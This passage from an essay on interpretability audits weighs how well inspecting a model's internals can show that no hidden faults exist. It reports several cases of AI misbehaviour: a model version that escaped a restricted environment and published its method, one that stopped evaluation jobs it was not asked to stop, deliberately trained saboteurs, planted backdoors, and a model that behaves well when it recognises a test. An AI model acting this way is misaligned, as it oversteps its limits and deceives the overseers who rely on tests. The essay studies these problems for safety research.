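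The difference from the earlier results probably has several causes, including the type of question. A secret word is a short answer that the model must represent to play its game. The misstated range instead depends on which detail of a prompt changes the model's answer, and the model may not represent that cause in a form that an oracle could put into words.

How much an oracle helps also depends on what else the auditor can do. Models in the secret-keeping tests had learned not to reveal their secrets, so asking them was of limited use. An agent that can edit a prompt and count the results can already test directly what causes a behaviour, and an oracle would have to add something to that. The oracle's users had also written two questions for each secret-keeping task and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts, which an auditor who doesn't know what is hidden can't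 do.

Oracles also have weaknesses. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the public oracles for the open model Qwen3. The answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and when asked for details, the oracles confidently produced false ones. Many apparent successes can be explained by the oracle paraphrasing the text around an activation, which an auditor could have read herself. Oracles can do this because most of their training consists of predicting nearby words.

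AuditBench's results fit this explanation fairly well. On the easiest models, its oracle tool was one of the two strongest tools that used activations, and it beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours, but such tools didn't help on the harder models. No experiment has varied the type of question, the planting method and the auditor's alternatives separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

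### The audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Companies also use internals to audit models in which nobody has planted a fault. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a model that the company gave only to selected partners because it could find and exploit security flaws. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it let staff use an early version widely. Twenty people working for 24 hours straight, at five minutes per feature, would read 5,760 features, so a review of that length can't rely on reading a whole dictionary of features.

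Software did the wide search. *Section 4b*, a page from an independent online summary of the card, describes a pipeline that picked out sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested, then used them to monitor samples of transcripts from the later stages of training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the summary, the autoencoder covered a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The pipeline could therefore find a problem only if the problem involved one of the chosen concepts and was visible at that layer.

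Researchers then studied particular incidents more closely, including reckless actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. Early versions of the model had shown plenty of visible misbehaviour for them to start from. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes one version that escaped from a restricted environment and then posted how it had done so on public websites. Another was asked to stop one evaluation job and stopped others too.

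*Section 4a* of the online summary reports that in such cases the autoencoder often showed active features for rule-breaking, concealment or strategic manipulation, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. Because the model was breaking a rule at the time, these features suggest that it wasn't doing so by mistake. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about a successor, Claude Mythos 5. According to its June 2026 system card, the model sometimes takes reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and its internals indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

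According to the online summary, Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview but thought that some risk remained. In the card, Anthropic calls the model the best-aligned it had trained, by essentially all available measures. It rates the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models, and warns that the methods in use "could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic misaligned action" in much more advanced systems. These conclusions rest on behavioural tests, pilot use and outside testing as well as analysis of the model's internals, so it is hard to say how much confidence that analysis added. It was most clearly useful for explaining actions that people had already noticed.

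### What a failed search is worth

The value of an audit that finds nothing depends on how often it would have found a fault that was there. Anthropic has tried to measure this for its own audit procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models. They conclude that Anthropic's audit would probably notice if a current Claude model were openly trying to sabotage the company.

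This result is useful, but it comes from only five models. An audit that catches just 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. One that wrongly flags three-quarters of harmless models would still pass both harmless ones about 6% of the time. The saboteurs also hadn't learned to hide what they were doing, and people worry most about those that have.

The larger games give better estimates, but for different faults. Suppose again that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden fault, and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls as follows:

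| Detection rate taken from | Rate | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, average tool on the hardest models | 22% | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's parallel investigators | 42% | 6.1% |
| AuditBench, best tool on all models | 58% | 4.5% |
| Activation differences, broad subject only | 91% | 1.0% |

The assumption about false alarms is generous. The AuditBench agent knows the model has a planted behaviour and always makes ten predictions. It would presumably still make ten on a model with no planted behaviour, and somebody would have to check each one before calling the model clean. Checking ten is manageable, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often people would accept a wrong one. An auditor of a real model also has to decide whether to stop looking, which the agent never has to do.

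Choosing the right row is harder, because the developer doesn't know how its model would have acquired a fault, and the detection rate varies enormously with that. The 91% applies to models that learned from data on a single subject, and the same method does far worse when the data are mixed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) similarly concludes in its subtitle that the interpretability of such test models "strongly depends on training methodology". Sheshadri and colleagues add that deliberate fine-tuning may change only a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault could be more diffuse and harder to find. They recommend testing every tool on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind is most like future ones.

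Auditors have also found faults that nobody planted. The verbaliser helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in the wrong language, and Anthropic's conversation agent detected that Claude 4 models tended to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. These cases show that the methods work outside games, but calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many natural faults the auditors missed. For auditing, Barez and colleagues prioritise methods that find a high share of faults and work on real cases. The games can measure that share only for faults that someone thought to plant.

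## Safety claims that need less human review

The workload objection assumes a strong safety argument, which has to rule out danger anywhere in the model. Someone must therefore examine every relevant unit and judge it correctly. A developer who makes a weaker claim can drop both requirements. A developer who wants to make the strong claim could have a program check a mathematical proof, or build a model with far fewer units to review. Each option reduces human review but has drawbacks.

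### Internals as one line of evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine an inspection of the model's internals with behavioural tests, monitoring and limits on what the model can access, so none of these has to prove on its own that the model contains nothing dangerous.

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda argues for using interpretability in roughly this way. He no longer believes that it is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He had believed this because a deceptive model can produce whatever answers people want, while its internal activity seems much harder to fake. He now thinks this argument is an "isolated demand for rigor", because it rejects behavioural tests for their flaws when interpretability has flaws just as deep. One of his reasons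 is that proving a negative is difficult, since nobody knows whether an auditor would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out a deception circuit.

Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that either kind of method will achieve this for superintelligent systems without a breakthrough. He would still use both, because interpretability may catch problems that other methods miss.

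A hypothetical example shows how much inspecting a model's internals could add to other checks. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden motive. Behavioural tests would detect the motive 60% of the time, monitoring 50% and inspection 40%, all without false alarms. If the methods fail independently, clean results from the tests and monitoring lower the chance to 2.2%, and a clean inspection lowers it further to 1.3%. But if inspection only catches motives that the other two would have caught, the chance stays at 2.2%. Reaching a combined detection rate of 99.9% would take ten independent methods that each detect the motive 50% of the time.

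This kind of evidence can require very little reading. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The researchers found that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. They used two contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted this direction while the model took the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

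The experiment didn't need a dictionary of features, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the two prompts. People still had to judge whether the subtraction had made the model less aware of the test or had damaged it in some other way, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty. The experiment was useful because it exposed misbehaviour. If the rate of misbehaviour had stayed at 0%, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the subtraction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested.

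Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before changing direction. It had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. It also saw no sign that the autoencoders' approximation error would go away. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which have a checkable result and resemble the problem it ultimately cares about. One example is extracting a goal that other researchers have planted. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

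A proxy task can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues more broadly that work on internals has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and only use a model's behaviour. As a result, the projects that continue are those that score well, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding.

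Developers can also argue that the limits they have placed on a model would prevent it from doing serious harm even if it were deceptive. A field called AI control aims to support this kind of argument. One commenter on Nanda's post writes that control research mostly relies on claims like "the AI can't do X", which remain useful even if training has taught the model to give reassuring answers. These claims don't require anyone to read the model's features, although someone has to check that the limits work.

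### The case for complete understanding

Barez and colleagues contrast this pragmatic approach with ambitious interpretability, in which researchers try to understand everything a model does. Supporters of ambitious interpretability argue that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures, so they still accept both of the requirements in the objection. Barez and colleagues rate the pragmatic approach high on scalability but only medium on robustness to deception.

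Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares behavioural experiments to debugging with print statements, each of which gives a few bits of possibly misleading information, whereas a proper debugger shows many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from current ones.

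A commenter on Gao's essay adds that if developers reward a model for producing a reassuring internal signal, they may teach it to produce the signal without removing the problem. The commenter argues that with a fuller understanding, they could correct the cause.

Gao accepts that the field is far from this goal. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones to measure progress. Another commenter doubts that the goal is attainable. To be certain of any answer about the model, a person would have to account for all of it, to show that no hidden structure elsewhere makes the answer wrong. This would be true even if she could look up the relevant details for each question instead of holding the whole model in mind.

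One possible solution, raised in the comments on Nanda's post, is to run only the part of a model that people understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, which might contain a deception circuit. They would then need to show only that the part they had already examined contains no such circuit.

This proposal faces several objections. In the same discussion, one commenter estimates that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they describe. Another points out that the exact strength of a feature can carry information that its label doesn't mention. The stripped-down model would probably also perform much worse, given Bushnaq's estimate of how much worse a model gets when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations of just one layer. People would still have to understand the 99.9%, so the proposal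 helps with incomplete coverage but does almost nothing to reduce the workload.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems." Eventually, he wants a test like a brain scan that has a high probability of identifying tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other issues. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix any problems found, and scan it again.

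Neither aim is a full absence claim, because a tool that detects most problems will miss some. Amodei is also less confident about timing than the 2027 goal suggests. He would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He set the earlier goal because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

People couldn't read all the features for such a scan themselves. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Reading a billion features at five minutes each and $50 an hour would take about 46,000 person-years and cost $4.2 billion. He expects automation to help, and describes progress as a matter of degree, with each advance making it possible to diagnose more problems.

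By late 2026, the published results were still well short of Anthropic's goal. Interpretability tools helped on only some of AuditBench's models, and in Anthropic's own audits they mostly explained behaviour that people had already noticed. Barez and colleagues are still unsure whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly. It would also be hard to show that Anthropic had reached the goal, because researchers can measure detection rates only for planted faults.

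### Proofs that a program can check

A mathematical proof could support an absence claim without anyone reading a list of features. It would also end the regress of models inspecting models, because a simple program can check a proof even if an untrustworthy AI system wrote it.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had a single layer with one attention head and about 8,300 weights. The models had to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time.

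The proofs have two parts. First, people write a program *C* that takes a model's weights and returns a number. They prove that, for any model *M* of this type,

*C*(*M*) ≤ the accuracy of *M*.

A computer then runs *C* on a particular model, and the result is a guaranteed minimum for that model's accuracy. The length of the whole proof is roughly the number of operations the computer performs.

The simplest version of *C* tries all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. Adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the number of cases by 64. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs.

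Understanding the model makes a shorter proof possible. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head attends mostly to the larger numbers and copies what it attends to. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so a number five higher than another gets roughly 480 times as much. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They could therefore write a program that checks only simplified inputs, which contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the model is correct on the relevant simplified inputs in every order, it must also be correct on the inputs that mix them.

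They wrote 102 proof strategies. The table compares four of them, with results averaged over the 151 models.

| Method of proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two parts of the model | 2 million | 61.0% |

The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee gets weaker because the explanation isn't exactly right. The weights also contain small, noise-like irregularities, and a proof must assume they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose 100 unexplained parts can each change an answer's score by up to 0.1, and the right answer leads by 3. In the worst case, together they change the score by 10, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation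 of unexplained errors as a key obstacle, and it is likely to get worse with more layers.

The guarantees are also averages. A guarantee of 95.3% allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. A backdoor that made the model fail on a single input would lower its accuracy by only 0.000006 percentage points. To rule out a backdoor, an auditor would need a guarantee of exactly 100% on a test that counts every dangerous output as a failure.

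### How far compact proofs have got

Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applied it to a network with a layer of neurons, which the models of Gross and colleagues lacked. Checking such a layer one input at a time takes on the order of 655 million operations for 10,000 inputs, 512 neurons and lists of 128 numbers. The paper instead tries to derive a bound mostly from the weights, which would reduce this to about 75,000 operations. It treats the neurons like the thin rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve.

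*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the same network. Its own explanation gave shorter proofs of stronger guarantees than earlier explanations did, which is good evidence that it describes the network better. But the networks were tiny. The paper reports results for groups with 24 and 120 elements, and even the larger group has only 14,400 possible inputs, which a computer could easily try in full.

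*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge an explanation that researchers have found by other means. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee that takes less computation to verify. Judging explanations this way helps researchers even when the guarantee is too weak for a safety argument.

People wrote all these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes deriving the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns a shared list of features for several layers. This would replace some of the human work, but the paper leaves building a formal compact proof to future work.

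People also have to state what the proof should establish. For the task of finding the largest of four numbers, they can do this in one line. Some safety properties can also be defined precisely. A program can probably test whether code skips the check of a website's certificate, so a developer could in principle try to prove that its model never writes such code. Nobody has an equivalent definition of deceiving a user. A valid proof about a crude substitute, such as never outputting a sentence from a list of known falsehoods, would not show that the model never deceives users. People would also have to decide which inputs the proof should cover.

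### Estimates in place of worst cases

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, is working on a less strict alternative called heuristic explanations. Researchers start by assuming that the unexplained parts of a model vary independently, and revise their estimate when they find a connection between those parts. In the earlier example, this gives a far more useful estimate than the worst case of 10. If the 100 changes of 0.1 are independent and each is as likely to be positive as negative, they typically add up to about 1, with only about a 0.1% chance of reducing the right answer's lead by more than 3.

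The Center doesn't require these explanations to make sense to people. It hopes that software can find them, much as training finds a model's weights, and that other software can use them to estimate how likely the model is to do something harmful. If this worked, people would specify the harm and the range of inputs but wouldn't have to label features or read circuits.

An estimate that assumes the parts are independent can be wrong. If an attacker has arranged for all 100 parts to push in the same direction when a trigger appears, that assumption fails in the case the auditor is worried about. The method would have to find the connection between the parts, which may be as hard as finding the backdoor.

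Even without an attacker, trained models may make such reasoning difficult. One commenter on Gao's essay used to be more optimistic about heuristic arguments but now sees practical problems, including self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers switch one off. The Center's test cases are still very small. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters".

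### Models with less to read

Developers could also train a model to be easier to interpret. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so a reviewer has far fewer connections to trace when working out what it does.

OpenAI published work on sparse models in November 2025, and Gao, who worked on it, compares the results with the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Small. That circuit contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and doesn't cover the neurons. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao says people can often fully understand one of these smaller circuits with a day's work.

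The sparse circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. Researchers usually replace everything outside a circuit with its average activation on examples of the task, which can leave information about the task in place. Gao and his colleagues instead used averages over all the training text, and the small circuits still produced the behaviour.

A day per circuit is still a lot of work if a model has many circuits, and Amodei expects ordinary models to contain millions. One million circuits at eight hours each would take about 4,400 person-years and cost $400 million at the rates used earlier. A sparse model might have a very different number of circuits, but the work would still grow with the number of things the model can do.

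Published circuits may also be easier to interpret than the rest of the model. Gao acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the isolated circuits. This matters little to a researcher studying one behaviour, but an auditor making an absence claim would have to explain the remaining neurons and connections too.

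The main drawback is limited capability. Most AI hardware is designed to multiply full tables of numbers, so it gains little when most entries are scattered zeros. Gao accepts that the approach itself can't scale to the leading models. Google DeepMind sees no sign that models designed for interpretability will become cheap enough at that scale. A developer might therefore be able to explain a small model thoroughly but still have to sell a much larger one that nobody understands.

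Gao suggests two ways to apply the work to existing models. Researchers could train a sparse model to match an ordinary model's internal activity on a narrow range of inputs, and study that instead. Or they could make only part of a network sparse and train it so that a particular behaviour stays in that part. Either would greatly reduce how much people have to read, but a sparse copy that matches the original on ordinary coding tasks may not match it on inputs containing a hidden trigger. Gao also hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from which researchers might learn how to build the next one.

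Barez and colleagues describe other versions of the same idea, including models with sparse features or sparse attention. They think it is still unclear whether any of these methods can lead to complete understanding.

### Comparing the options

The table compares what each option would require if it worked as its supporters hope.

| Option | What people must judge | How human work grows with the model | Can it support an absence claim? |
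|---|---|---|---|
| Internals as one line of evidence | Selected findings, and whether other methods would miss the same dangers | Slowly, if there is a specific suspicion to test | No |
| Compact proof | The property to prove, the range of inputs and the soundness of the method | Quickly while people write the proofs, slowly if software does | Yes, for properties that people can define exactly |
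| Heuristic explanation | The property, the range of inputs and the reliability of the estimates | Slowly, if software finds the explanations | Only as an estimated probability |
| Weight-sparse model | What each circuit does and whether it is dangerous | With the number of circuits | Yes, if people can explain the whole model |

Developers can support only the weaker claim for today's large models. It suits a decision with limited consequences, such as whether to let a coding model work in a restricted environment where people review its changes. The developer can tolerate some chance of a hidden backdoor there because the model's limited access limits the damage. If the model had unrestricted access to a company's servers, the same chance might be unacceptable, and a few more inspections that found no backdoor would probably not reduce it enough.

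The other options could be combined. A proof about a sparse model has fewer connections to account for, and people who understood the model's circuits could write a better explanation for the proof to use. An auditor could then try to prove, without reading every circuit herself, that a small code-writing model never skips a certificate check. She would still need a proof method that works on language models, and the developer would have to accept a less capable model in exchange for the guarantee.
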